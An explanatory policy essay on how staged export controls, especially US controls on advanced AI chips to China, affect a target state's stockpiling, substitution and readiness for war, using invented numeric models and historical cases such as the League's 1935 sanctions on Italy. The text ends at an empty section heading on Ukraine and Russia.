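# How staged export controls affect a target state's military and technological behaviour

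## What are staged export controls, and how can a target state respond?

An export control is a government's restriction on what firms may sell or send abroad. Most export controls cover strategic goods, meaning weapons and civilian products that an army could also use. A staged export control is one that a government tightens in steps, typically from a licence requirement to routine refusal to an embargo, and the government can also reverse those steps. The state that imposes the control is the sender, and the state it is aimed at is the target. The United States used staged controls against Japan in 1940–41 and against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and since 2018 it has built up controls on sales of advanced computer chips to China.

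States that impose export controls usually say they want to slow a rival's armed forces. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on how the target responds, and going without the controlled goods is only one of its options.

### One chip, from open sale to embargo

Data centres run artificial intelligence (AI) models on processors such as the H200 from the American firm Nvidia. Without export controls, a Chinese cloud company could order these processors much as a customer in Ohio would, and only price and delivery time would matter.

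The first step is a licence requirement, under which the exporter may ship only with approval from a government office (in the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS). How many chips get through depends on the review policy, which is the assumption officials start from when they review an application. Under the mildest policy, they approve unless they find a reason not to, but the buyer still loses time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed chip and information-technology companies in March 2026. According to its *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, 56 percent had waited more than 180 days on average for a decision, and 54 percent had lost business to the delays.

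Under case-by-case review, officials start with no assumption that they will approve or refuse an export. They have reviewed exports of the H200 chip to China this way since January 2026, under the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, that shipments of the H200 to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples. Officials review an application case by case only if it meets all the conditions, and they can still refuse it.

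Before that date the H200 stood one step higher, under a presumption of denial, which meant officials refused applications unless they saw a special reason to approve them. Officials say in *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that exporters "can always apply", but in practice few do. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the old policy as "effectively barring" the chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year once it dropped the presumption, since firms are more likely to apply when officials will consider the case. The number of refused licences therefore understates how many sales a presumption of denial prevents, because exporters never seek a licence for many of them.

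An embargo bans the good, either by law or by refusing every licence. It can differ from the previous step only in wording. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* points out that when the United States "prohibited" sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) to China in 2024, it did so through a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, likewise judges that the broad American chip rule of October 2022 amounted to an embargo on Chinese firms, although officials kept case-by-case review for foreign-owned factories in China.

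| Step | What the sender does | What the target can still buy | What the target learns about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | Makes each sale wait for permission | Most of what it orders, but later | Supply now depends on a foreign government |
| Case-by-case review | Weighs each application, often against published conditions | The orders that pass | Access has a ceiling, and officials can move it |
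| Presumption of denial | Refuses unless it sees a special reason to approve | Very little, apart from weaker models below the control threshold | The sender intends to keep it behind |
| Embargo | Bans the sale, or refuses every licence | Nothing from the sender | It must find another source, make the good or do without |

The last column covers trade expectations, meaning what a state's leaders believe about their future access to foreign goods and markets. Easing controls also shapes these beliefs. In 2025 the United States imposed licence requirements on chip-design software for China, then lifted them within weeks as part of a trade bargain. In the same dispute it suspended licences already issued for machine tools and aviation equipment. A buyer who has seen this has reason to treat even an approved licence as temporary.

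### The legal instruments

A dual-use good has both civilian and military uses. An H200 chip can rank products for a shopping site or run a weapons simulation, and a customs officer cannot tell by looking at the chip which use it is for. Governments therefore base their controls on the product's performance, the buyer, or the declared use.

The Entity List is the main American control on buyers. It names foreign organisations and people to whom specified exports need a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. According to BIS's *Entity List*, officials first published the list in 1997 to flag buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and have since widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests.

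The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that firms make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In June 2026, for example, the German company Robert Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese firm Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. The shipments were worth about $72 million.

Allied coordination matters because a control does little if the target can buy the same good from another country. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies aligned their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, though they often quarrelled. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, by John Krige and Mario Daniels (Issues in Science and Technology), recounts how the Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German firms to break their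 gas pipeline contracts with Moscow, then backed down when the European governments resisted. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus. A new or revised control there takes three years on average, according to CSIS, which helps explain why Washington now prefers to work with small groups of allies and to use its own rules that apply beyond US borders.

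### Chips, the tools that make them, and files

Training and running AI models takes compute, which is processing capacity supplied mostly by specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for controlling it: large training runs need big, power-hungry buildings that outsiders can detect; a government can keep chips from a buyer; and officials can count chips and rate their speed. The cap on H200 sales, set at half of American shipments, only makes sense because chips can be counted. Ansari also cautions that export controls alone give the sender no way to verify where a chip goes or what it does after the sale.

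A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without owning them, by renting computing time in a third country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling this service fell outside its rules. A rule of November 2026 changed this by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's speed rating. The H200 rule sets its ceiling at 21,000 units per chip, so the threshold equals roughly 570 chips of that class. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, which means a sender can sometimes tighten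 controls on hardware it has already exported.

Chipmaking tools differ from chips because each tool can keep making chips for years. A late control on tools therefore leaves the target with a production line as well as a stock. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers have stored enough of the Dutch firm ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, to cover three years of expansion. It also reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Unlike most chips, tools need continued support from their maker, so the sender can still restrict maintenance after the sale.

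Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. The seller keeps the original, the buyer can make more copies, and refusing later sales does not remove the copies the buyer already has. The United States introduced its first control on weights in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip controls still limit what a holder can do with the file, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware.

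### What the target can do

A target can concede, stockpile, evade, substitute, retaliate or use force, and nothing stops it from doing several of these together.

Concession means changing the conduct that the sender objects to. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, did this after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2016 for re-exporting goods to Iran in breach of American sanctions. It settled with the Justice Department and came off the list in 2017. ZTE was a firm with a specific offence to settle, however, whereas Steinfeld observes that later American controls aimed openly at holding back Chinese technology. A state can hardly satisfy that demand without giving up the capability it wants, so it is left to barter. In July 2025, for example, the United States dropped its licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American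 firms.

Staged export controls give a target state the warning it needs to stockpile. Officials take time to draft rules, firms hear that rules are coming, and temporary general licences can allow some sales to continue after the rules take effect. The US Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes all three. It also reports that Chinese antitrust terms have, since 2020, required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which may help them stockpile.

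Evasion means obtaining the good in breach of the rules, and it generally needs a willing or careless seller or middleman. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, sent machines worth about $126 million to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a listed Chinese company without a licence. In February 2026 it agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $252 million. Firms can also avoid controls lawfully. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS never listed the new owner's company, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers.

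Substitution means making the good at home or buying someone else's. It can outlast the control that prompted it, and a target may turn down a good that the sender has decided to release. In *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, Roy (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200. If this one official's account is right, moving a chip to a less strict stage of control does not by itself restore the earlier trade.

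A target state can retaliate by restricting something the sender needs, as China did with rare earths in 2025. The rarest and most serious response is force. The standard example is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, months after losing access to American oil.

### Three effects, and what to compare them with

These responses produce three effects. The denial effect is the capability the target loses, or gains only later, because supply is restricted. The acceleration effect is the extra domestic capability the target builds because supply is restricted or because it expects a restriction. The provocation effect is the increase in the target's readiness to use or threaten force because of a restriction. All three can occur at once, so evidence for one does not refute the others.

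The word "because" in each definition requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the target would have built, bought or attacked without the control. In an invented example, a target makes 10 units of computing capacity today. In five years, it would make 40 units and import 100 without the control, but make 70 and import 30 with it. Denial therefore removes 70 units and acceleration adds 30, leaving the target with 100 units instead of 140. An observer who tracks only domestic output would see growth from 10 to 70 and credit the control with 60 units of acceleration, twice the true figure. With imports at 30, domestic output would have to exceed 110 for the control to leave the target better supplied than open trade would.

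In China, too, it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from what would have happened without them. In 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its chip controls, the Chinese government adopted a plan to build a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, so some of the growth since 2018 would have happened anyway. CSIS argues that the controls nonetheless sped things up by winning over Chinese companies and research organisations that had been less committed to replacing American technology. Its best evidence is from 2025, when the United States restricted design software. Beijing moved funding to local software firms when the restriction began, and the urgency persisted after Washington lifted it. The close timing makes a causal link plausible, but the funding does not show how much better the firms' software became or how much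 of the money would have come later anyway.

Open trade also affects a target state's capabilities, so it is not a neutral baseline for judging controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that before 2018 American licensing policy let American firms sell products and services across the chip supply chain in China, which helped China develop some competitive capabilities. Without controls, Chinese industry might have grown more slowly for lack of urgency, or faster with better foreign tools and training. Buyers who expect a control also stockpile, which raises imports just before it takes effect and lowers them just after, so a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the denial effect.

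Provocation is the hardest of the three to measure. Governments impose their harshest controls on states they already regard as dangerous, often during a crisis, and the same dispute might have led to war without the controls. Wars are also rare, so researchers cannot average over many similar cases and must rely on what leaders wrote and said while deciding.

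## How does tightening in steps differ from cutting off supply at once?

Tightening in steps gives the target notice that an overnight cutoff does not. Notice matters because the target's capability depends on the supply it can get now, while its willingness to pay for a substitute depends on the supply it expects to get later. An early, mild step can therefore lead the target to start a domestic programme before the step has denied it anything.

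### A licence requirement that stops nothing

In an example with invented numbers, losing an imported component would cost the target state 100, and building a domestic plant to replace it would cost 30. While the state's leaders think access is 90 percent likely to continue, their expected loss is 10 (a 10 percent chance of losing 100), so the plant isn't worth building. The sender then introduces a licence requirement and approves every application, so no shipment stops. But each order now depends on a foreign official, and the leaders lower their estimate to 60 percent. Their expected loss rises to 40, more than the cost of the plant, so they build it.

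In general, the target state builds its own plant when (1 − p) × L > C, where p is the probability its leaders assign to keeping access, L is the loss from a cutoff and C is the cost of the plant. If C is 30 percent of L, the target builds once p falls below 70 percent. A fall from 95 to 75 percent would therefore not lead it to build, but a fall from 72 to 68 percent would. The sender cannot observe p, so it has trouble knowing in advance which step will lead the target to build.

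The target may keep its new plant even after the sender loosens the control. Suppose the sender drops the licence requirement and the leaders' estimate recovers to 80 percent. The expected loss is now 20, too little to justify building a new plant. But the target has already spent the 30, and it will keep the plant open as long as running it costs less than the plant is worth as insurance. Chinese efforts to replace American chip-design software fit this pattern, since they continued after a 2025 restriction that lasted a few weeks.

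The example generously assumes that the plant would recover the whole loss from a cutoff. If it could recover only half, the tipping point would fall to 40 percent, and at 60 percent the target would go on importing. The example also assumes that the plant takes a long time to build, since leaders who could build it in a week would wait for the cutoff. It ignores stockpiling, which may be cheaper than building and which Huawei chose when it expected to lose its chip suppliers. Finally, while imports continue, the target's own manufacturers will usually prefer the better foreign component, so the government may have to support a plant with few customers until the sender starts refusing licences.

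### When the target comes out ahead

Whether a control leaves the target weaker also depends on when we measure its strength. In a second invented example, a control removes 100 units of imports a year, while the acceleration effect adds a growing amount of domestic output.

| Year | Imports removed | Extra domestic output | Net for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | −80 | −80 |
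| 2 | 100 | 45 | −55 | −135 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | −20 | −155 |
| 4 | 100 | 125 | +25 | −130 |
| 5 | 100 | 175 | +75 | −55 |
| 6 | 100 | 230 | +130 | +75 |

The target comes out ahead each year from year four, but it does not make up its accumulated losses until year six. The running total is the better guide to strength for goods that can be stockpiled, such as missiles, while the yearly figure matters more for capacity that is lost if unused, such as computing time. A sender that expects a crisis within three years could reasonably accept this trade-off, but one planning for a ten-year rivalry probably should not.

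The table's results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the target would have imported the same 100 units every year. If its imports would have grown by 20 percent a year under open trade, the control would remove about 249 units in year six, and the target would still be behind both for that year and in total. The second is that a domestic unit is as good as an imported one. If it were only half as useful, the target would not come out ahead in any single year until year six, and by then it would have lost more than 260 units overall. The table also leaves out what the money and engineers could have produced elsewhere.

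Tightening in steps can give the target time to build domestic capacity before it loses imports. Suppose the sender requires export licences for two years but refuses none, then imposes the embargo, and the target's domestic programme begins with the first step. The target gains 20 units in year one and 45 in year two while its imports continue. In year three the embargo removes 100 units and domestic plants replace 80. The shortfall of 20 is smaller than the 65 units already gained, so the target's running total of gains and losses never drops below zero. This is close to a worst case for the sender, because it assumes that a threat makes the programme grow as fast as a real shortage would.

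### The case for one sharp blow

Most research on the pace of restrictions concerns economic sanctions, a wider group of measures that includes bans on loans and on buying the target's exports. Senders generally use sanctions to change a government's behaviour, whereas export controls often aim only to limit its capability. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) give the best-known advice against gradual sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, under the heading "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw". They studied 174 episodes from the First World War to 2000 and argue that time lets the target find other suppliers, build alliances and rally its public, while the sender's own firms and foreign competitors undercut the measure.

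*1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, Ristuccia's paper on the League of Nations, takes up the economist Albert Hirschman's argument for cutting off trade quickly. When trade stops, a country's immediate loss is much greater than the loss that remains once it has rearranged its production. A sudden cutoff inflicts the larger loss, while a gradual one lets the target rearrange some of its production beforehand.

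The statistics are consistent with this advice but do not prove it. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. These figures measure how long sanctions lasted, not how gradually the sender imposed them. A sender can impose a total embargo in a day and keep it for decades. Success also shortens an episode, because the sender normally lifts the sanctions once the target gives in. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that causality runs both ways. Long episodes attract a rival power willing to help the target, and that help prolongs them further.

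Their figures give better support for imposing heavy costs. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national product, and failed ones 1.6 percent, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. Where the sender wanted to weaken the target's military potential, the purpose closest to that of export controls, the averages were 2.1 percent for successes and 0.7 percent for failures. Trade controls used alone succeeded in 25 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for packages that combined financial, export and import sanctions. A sender that relies on export controls alone is therefore using one of the weaker tools, however quickly it acts.

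The 1990 embargo on Iraq came as close as any modern case to cutting off supply at once. The United Nations imposed it within days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that August, and almost every country took part. In December, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott argued in the *Washington Post* that the sanctions would work. War began a month later, and their book counts the episode as a failure for sanctions because military force overwhelmed whatever the embargo contributed. But the case is an awkward test, because the embargo had too little time before the war to show whether it could have worked alone. The book also cites President George H. W. Bush's admission that sanctions filled the time until an army was ready.

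### The case for steps

The first argument for steps is that a threat may be enough. A target that gives way to a threat never suffers the sanction, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out some of the successes. Cato Unbound, in a 2014 discussion of sanctions on Iran and Russia, says that sometimes "even the mere threat of sanctions delivers the desired result". The League of Nations used such a threat in 1921 to dissuade Yugoslavia from invading Albania. Joost van Hamel, the head of the League's legal section, thought the economic weapon "works better by being kept in store". The Yugoslav case and van Hamel's remark both come from a set of historians' reviews in *Book Forum* (Schaefer, Coates and colleagues, 2022), in which Jamie Martin observes that the League-era successes all involved fairly weak states.

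The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues that allies give way more readily than adversaries because they expect less future conflict, and so worry less that a concession will hurt them in later disputes. Its examples include American financial pressure on Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 and pressure on allies in the 1970s to give up nuclear weapons plans. States mostly aim strategic export controls at rivals, who have the strongest reasons to refuse. Even when a rival refuses, the threat lowers its expectations of trade, and the rival may start building before the sender has stopped any shipments.

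A sender that moves in steps also keeps something to bargain with. Hufbauer and colleagues note that the United States had little economic leverage left over North Korea and Iran because its own sanctions had already ended nearly all trade with them. Relief can also be an incentive. In Libya, the promise to lift extensive sanctions became valuable, and Muammar Gaddafi surrendered first the suspects in the Pan Am bombing and later his programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A sender can make the same offer after a sudden embargo, but in either case the target must believe it. CSIS argues that Washington has damaged its credibility by trading export controls for economic concessions. Allies now have reason to fear that they will bear the cost of a joint control and that the United States will then drop it.

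Allied consent may be the best reason to begin with a narrow control, because a sender can seldom cut off supply by itself. Hufbauer and colleagues recognise that decisive sanctions usually need partners, who take time to persuade. In the episodes that aimed at military potential, cooperation averaged 2.9 on their four-point scale in successes and 2.4 in failures. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article comparing CoCom with today's controls on China, argues that allied agreement is fragile and depends on Washington keeping its controls selective. It describes how Cold War controls that began narrowly kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged suppliers to defect. So a modest first step may win allies, but later steps may drive them away.

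Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, compares 20 cases of American economic pressure and takes a position between the two camps. She recommends a campaign that the sender keeps adjusting as the target and the market respond, with enough force to have a political effect but not so much that it hardens the target's resolve. She also treats adaptation by the target as inevitable. Adaptation is a bigger problem for a sender trying to hold back a rival's technology than for one seeking a quick concession. If the sender controls nearly all the supply and wants only to deny the target access, the arguments about threats and bargaining matter much less, and the sender has good reason to move quickly.

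### The League's partial sanctions on Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League's sanctions took effect on 18 November. According to Ristuccia, members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying its goods, and stopped selling it a list of war materials. The list left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel. Members postponed a decision on adding them, then dropped the idea in January 1936 because they thought it would probably not work. In March the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil embargo again, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* quotes Winston Churchill's complaint that the League banned exports of aluminium to Italy, although this was almost the only metal Italy produced in surplus.

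The major powers of the 1930s chose a gradual approach because, as Ristuccia explains, they believed a limited embargo would give an aggressor time to reconsider and would spare their own trade. They expected the war to last more than a year, which would leave time for further measures. British and French leaders also feared that harsher action might bring war with Italy.

Italy reacted in 1935 to the threat of an oil embargo that was never imposed. Ristuccia finds that the Italian price index for oil products rose about 41 percent, from 85.1 in June to 120.3 in November. The government took control of oil imports in October and raised fuel taxes to reduce consumption. The League's experts estimated that by December Italy held at least 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil and oil products, while its forces in the war zone used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If those forces had priority, the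 stocks would have lasted them at least 23 months. Fear of sanctions cannot explain all of this, because a government planning an invasion would have stored fuel anyway. Expectations could also hurt the target. In his response to reviewers, collected by Schaefer and colleagues, the historian Nicholas Mulder notes that private lenders lost confidence in Italy in the spring and summer of 1935 and created an effective financial boycott months before the League acted.

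The sanctions that did take effect worked too slowly to stop the war. Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023) describes their aim as draining Italy of foreign exchange until Mussolini could no longer supply his army. *Efficacy of Trade Ban*, a newspaper report from October 1935, cites an estimate that Italy's gold and foreign credits would last 15 months. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May 1936, seven months after the invasion began. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* recounts that Mussolini meanwhile used the sanctions to rally support at home and blamed the sanctioning countries for economic hardship.

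Even a full embargo in November might not have stopped Italy's war in Ethiopia. Ristuccia considers Italy's fuel stocks and the equipment it had already assembled enough to win the war, whatever economic measures the League took. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that a full embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week", but the remark comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter and is hard to reconcile with those fuel stocks. The civilian economy was more exposed, though Ristuccia calculates that industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal.

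The success of an oil embargo depended on the United States, then the world's largest producer and not a League member. In February 1936 the League's experts concluded that an embargo by members alone would only make oil more expensive and harder to get, but that it would work if the Americans limited their exports to the pre-1935 level. Ristuccia's working paper concluded that the League would have failed on its own. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (Ristuccia 2000), concludes that an embargo covering fuel oil and oil residues could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports at peacetime levels. Even that was uncertain, since the Senate refused to give President Roosevelt the authority to impose an oil embargo on Italy, according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*. The League's failure is therefore less clear evidence against gradual sanctions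 than it may seem, because the missing supplier would have weakened a sudden embargo too.

Italy also shows what happens when the target cannot build the plant in the first example. Mussolini admitted in 1934 that Italy would still need imported liquid fuel. After the sanctions, his government pushed hard for economic self-sufficiency and reduced imports of machinery, food and some raw materials, but fuel imports rose.

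### Did fear of blockade drive conquest?

A state that cannot make a good can try to seize the land that produces it. Mulder discusses this response in *The Economic Weapon* (2022), a history of sanctions between 1914 and 1945. He estimates that hunger made worse by the Allied blockade in the First World War killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in Germany. Statesmen on both sides believed afterwards, wrongly in his view, that the blockade had decided the war. The League of Nations then adopted economic sanctions for use in peacetime. The threat of sanctions restrained small states in the 1920s, but in the 1930s, Mulder argues, it pushed Germany, Italy and Japan towards self-sufficiency and conquest.

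In the terms of the first example, fear of a future blockade lowered p while trade was still open, and territory corresponds to the plant. Mulder's evidence for Germany includes the timing of the Four Year Plan for rearmament and self-sufficiency, which Hitler's government launched in 1936 after watching the League act against Italy. He also cites Hitler's reported remark to a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine so that Germany's enemies could not starve it out again. Drezner (2022) likewise writes in *How not to sanction* that sanctions in the late 1930s and early 1940s helped start and widen the Second World War.

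The reviewers admire the book but raise serious difficulties. Liane Hewitt points out that the historian Henry Cord Meyer had already made much of the argument about Germany in 1955. Meyer traced the turn towards a self-sufficient bloc in central Europe to 1916, when Friedrich Naumann's book *Mitteleuropa* found a mass readership. That was before the League existed, so its sanctions could at most have strengthened an older ambition. Mulder replies that what German writers imagined during the First World War was very different from what officials decided in the 1930s, when ministries and companies were still divided between a continental bloc and world trade. The League may therefore have affected those decisions, but his reply does not show how much.

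Benjamin Coates questions Mulder's claim that sanctions failed because they were so powerful that governments found them difficult to use. Coates thinks this comes close to the familiar excuse that sanctions would work if only someone tried them fully. Rhode, in *Book Review*, objects that Mulder makes wartime food supplies in Germany and its allies look better than they were, and gives too little attention to economics. If Rhode is right, Germans had better grounds to fear another blockade than Mulder allows, which would support Mulder's link between that fear and later policy.

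The harder problem is that Hitler had reason to expect a blockade because he was planning aggression. A government content with its borders would have had much less to fear from the League. The evidence therefore better supports a narrower claim, that fear of being cut off influenced which territory Germany wanted and how soon it was prepared to fight for it, but that its ambition to overturn the European settlement also had other sources.

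## Why would a cutoff make a state more likely to fight, or less?

Many scholars of international relations think trade helps keep the peace because war would interrupt it. If they are right, a sender that cuts off a target's supplies also removes one of the target's reasons not to fight. But the cutoff also leaves the target's forces short of equipment, and leaders who expect to lose have little reason to start a war. The effect depends largely on timing, because a shortage can take months or years to weaken an army, while leaders who expect one can act immediately.

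### Trade that leaders expect to lose

Copeland (2022) argues in *When Trade Leads to War* that trade can make leaders more or less likely to fight, depending on whether they expect it to last. Imports and foreign markets make a great power richer and technologically stronger, which supports its armed forces, but they also make it vulnerable to anyone who can withhold them. Leaders who expect trade to continue will accept that vulnerability and behave cautiously, since aggression would put the trade at risk. If they instead expect restrictions, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may use force to secure supplies while they still can.

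A dependent state can become dangerous even when what it buys has not changed. Copeland's main example is Japan, which let itself become dependent on foreign resources and markets between 1880 and 1930. France, Britain and the United States then retreated into closed economic blocs. Japan tried to control trade with its neighbours, which made it look more aggressive and gave the British and Americans new grounds for restricting its access to raw materials.

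Copeland also applies the theory to Russia, where the fear was of losing gas sales. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the European Union bought about 40 percent of its natural gas from Russia. Prospectors found some two trillion cubic metres of gas in eastern Ukraine in 2010, and in 2013 Ukraine signed an agreement with Shell to develop the field. If Ukraine had become a rival supplier, Russia would have lost leverage over both Ukraine and Europe. Copeland thinks this prospect reinforced a decision President Putin made mainly for other reasons. The example makes the theory broader but harder to refute, because most great powers can find some economic advantage they expect to lose. A convincing test needs records of what leaders expected before they chose war.

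Copeland discussed Taiwan in the same article, published in August 2022, two months before the United States introduced its broad chip controls. China then depended on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-end chips, by his figures, and only Taiwan could mass-produce the most advanced ones at high quality. He argued that if Chinese officials suspected Washington was about to cut off this supply, they might decide to take the island rather than accept long-term decline. In June 2022, a prominent Chinese economist had said publicly that China should invade and take the chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised assuring Beijing that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines needed to make them.

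The October controls went against part of that advice, since they covered advanced AI chips. China has not attacked Taiwan since, but this doesn't refute Copeland, who claimed only that a cutoff would raise the risk. A bigger problem for his argument is that an invader might not be able to use what it captured. An army that seizes an oil field can often repair it and pump the oil, but Copeland concedes that an invasion of Taiwan might destroy the chip plants and would bring severe sanctions. Any surviving plants would also depend on maintenance from foreign toolmakers. China might still want to deprive the United States of the same chips, but that is a different motive from securing its own supply.

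### Why a promise may not be enough

Since war destroys lives and property, both sides should usually prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell showed why states may fail to reach one even when both know all the facts. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, use this reasoning in a model of trade rivalry. A state that is about to become weaker wants terms that reflect its present strength. Its rival can promise those terms but cannot bind itself to keep them once the balance has shifted, which is known as the commitment problem. The declining state foresees that its rival will exploit its later weakness, so it may choose to start a preventive war before it weakens.

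An example with invented numbers shows how a cutoff can create this problem. The target wants a territory worth 100, which the sender holds. If it went to war, the target would lose 20 from the fighting, plus 25 from the end of its trade with the sender if that trade still flows. Its chance of winning is 50 percent today and would be 20 percent after two years without supply.

| When the target fights | Expected gain | Cost of war | Trade forfeited | Value of fighting |
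|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, while trade flows | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Now, after the cutoff | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| After two years without supply | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Before the cutoff, the target gains so little from fighting that offering it a tenth of the territory would keep the peace. The cutoff leaves the target with no trade to lose, which raises the value of fighting from 5 to 30 even though the target is no stronger. It also limits how long fighting remains worthwhile. If the target's chance of winning falls steadily, fighting is worth 15 after one year and nothing after two.

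Suppose war would cost the sender 20 as well. The sender could then expect to keep 30 by fighting, so any deal that gives the target between 30 and 70 would leave both better off. But suppose the territory's value comes from its income of 10 a year for ten years. The sender can hand over at most 20 during the two years in which the target could still fight with some hope of success. The target has to take the rest on trust, and 20 is less than the 30 it expects from fighting now. In Liu and Wen's general version, the declining state attacks when even the most it could be given today would not make up for the bargaining power it is about to lose.

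The sender could solve the problem by handing over enough of the territory at once, if the target could hold it. The sender could also restore supply, which would return the value of fighting to 5. A promise of future licences may not persuade the target, because the sender can revoke them. Delivering two years' worth of goods in advance would be more convincing, but it would also give the target the strength the control was meant to deny it.

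The same example can include Copeland's point about expectations. If p is again the leaders' estimate of their chance of keeping access, the trade they expect to lose by fighting is worth 25p, so fighting now is worth 30 − 25p. That value rises from 7.5 when they see a 90 percent chance of continued trade to 25 when they see a 20 percent chance, so most of the increase can come before the sender has stopped any shipments.

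These calculations assume that leaders care only about the average result. A target that fights now has a 50 percent chance of losing the war, in which case it gives up 20 and gains nothing. If its leaders would also lose power after a defeat, and they valued that power at 60, fighting after the cutoff would be worth zero to them on average. Leaders may also misjudge their 50 percent chance of winning, and those who overrate their army could choose war even without a cutoff.

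### How a control can make war less likely

In the example, the target has no reason to fight after two years. By then, the denial effect has made the sender safer, provided there was no war in the meantime. A sender with a large military lead has less to fear during those two years, because the target would be unlikely to win a war even at the start.

Controls can also remove a reason for the sender to attack. Suppose that with open trade the target's chance of winning a war would rise from 50 to 80 percent. The sender would then have a motive to strike before the target became too strong. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) uses a formal model and two historical cases to argue that sanctions can smooth out shifts in power that would otherwise lead to such a war. In this example, a control that held the target's chance near 50 percent would give neither side a reason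 to hurry, but one that pushed it down to 20 percent would give the target, rather than the sender, a motive for war. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, a summary of that research, reports that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can raise it.

The moderate level is hard to find because the sender would have to know how fast the target would have grown with open trade and how quickly it can replace the missing goods. McCormack and Pascoe add that a rival's continued growth does not prove that sanctions failed. That is correct, but a government can easily use the same argument to defend a control that has achieved nothing.

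Liu and Wen similarly conclude that a rising state's trade barriers can give its declining rival less reason to start a preventive war, because they make the rising state's market worth less to anyone who might fight over it. This works only if the barriers lower the market's value enough and the rising state prefers a poorer peace to a war over a larger market. The war in their model is mainly a trade war, and the rising state chooses its own barriers, so the result only indirectly supports controls that a rival imposes.

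A sender can also deter an attack by holding further sanctions in reserve. The trade worth 25 in the example restrains the target only while the target still has it, so a total embargo leaves the sender with no trade to threaten. *Sunk Costs*, a CSIS paper by Gerard DiPippo and Jude Blanchette, examines how far such threats could protect Taiwan. It distinguishes general deterrence, which discourages an attack in ordinary times, from immediate deterrence, which stops one during a crisis, and argues that sanctions are better suited to the first. Chinese leaders probably already expect sanctions if they attack, so repeating the threat in a crisis would add little. To change their minds at that point, Western governments would have to act earlier and more harshly than Beijing expected, just when many allies would be urging restraint. The paper also argues that threatening sanctions would probably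 fail without a credible military threat as well.

### A model of Ukraine and Russia

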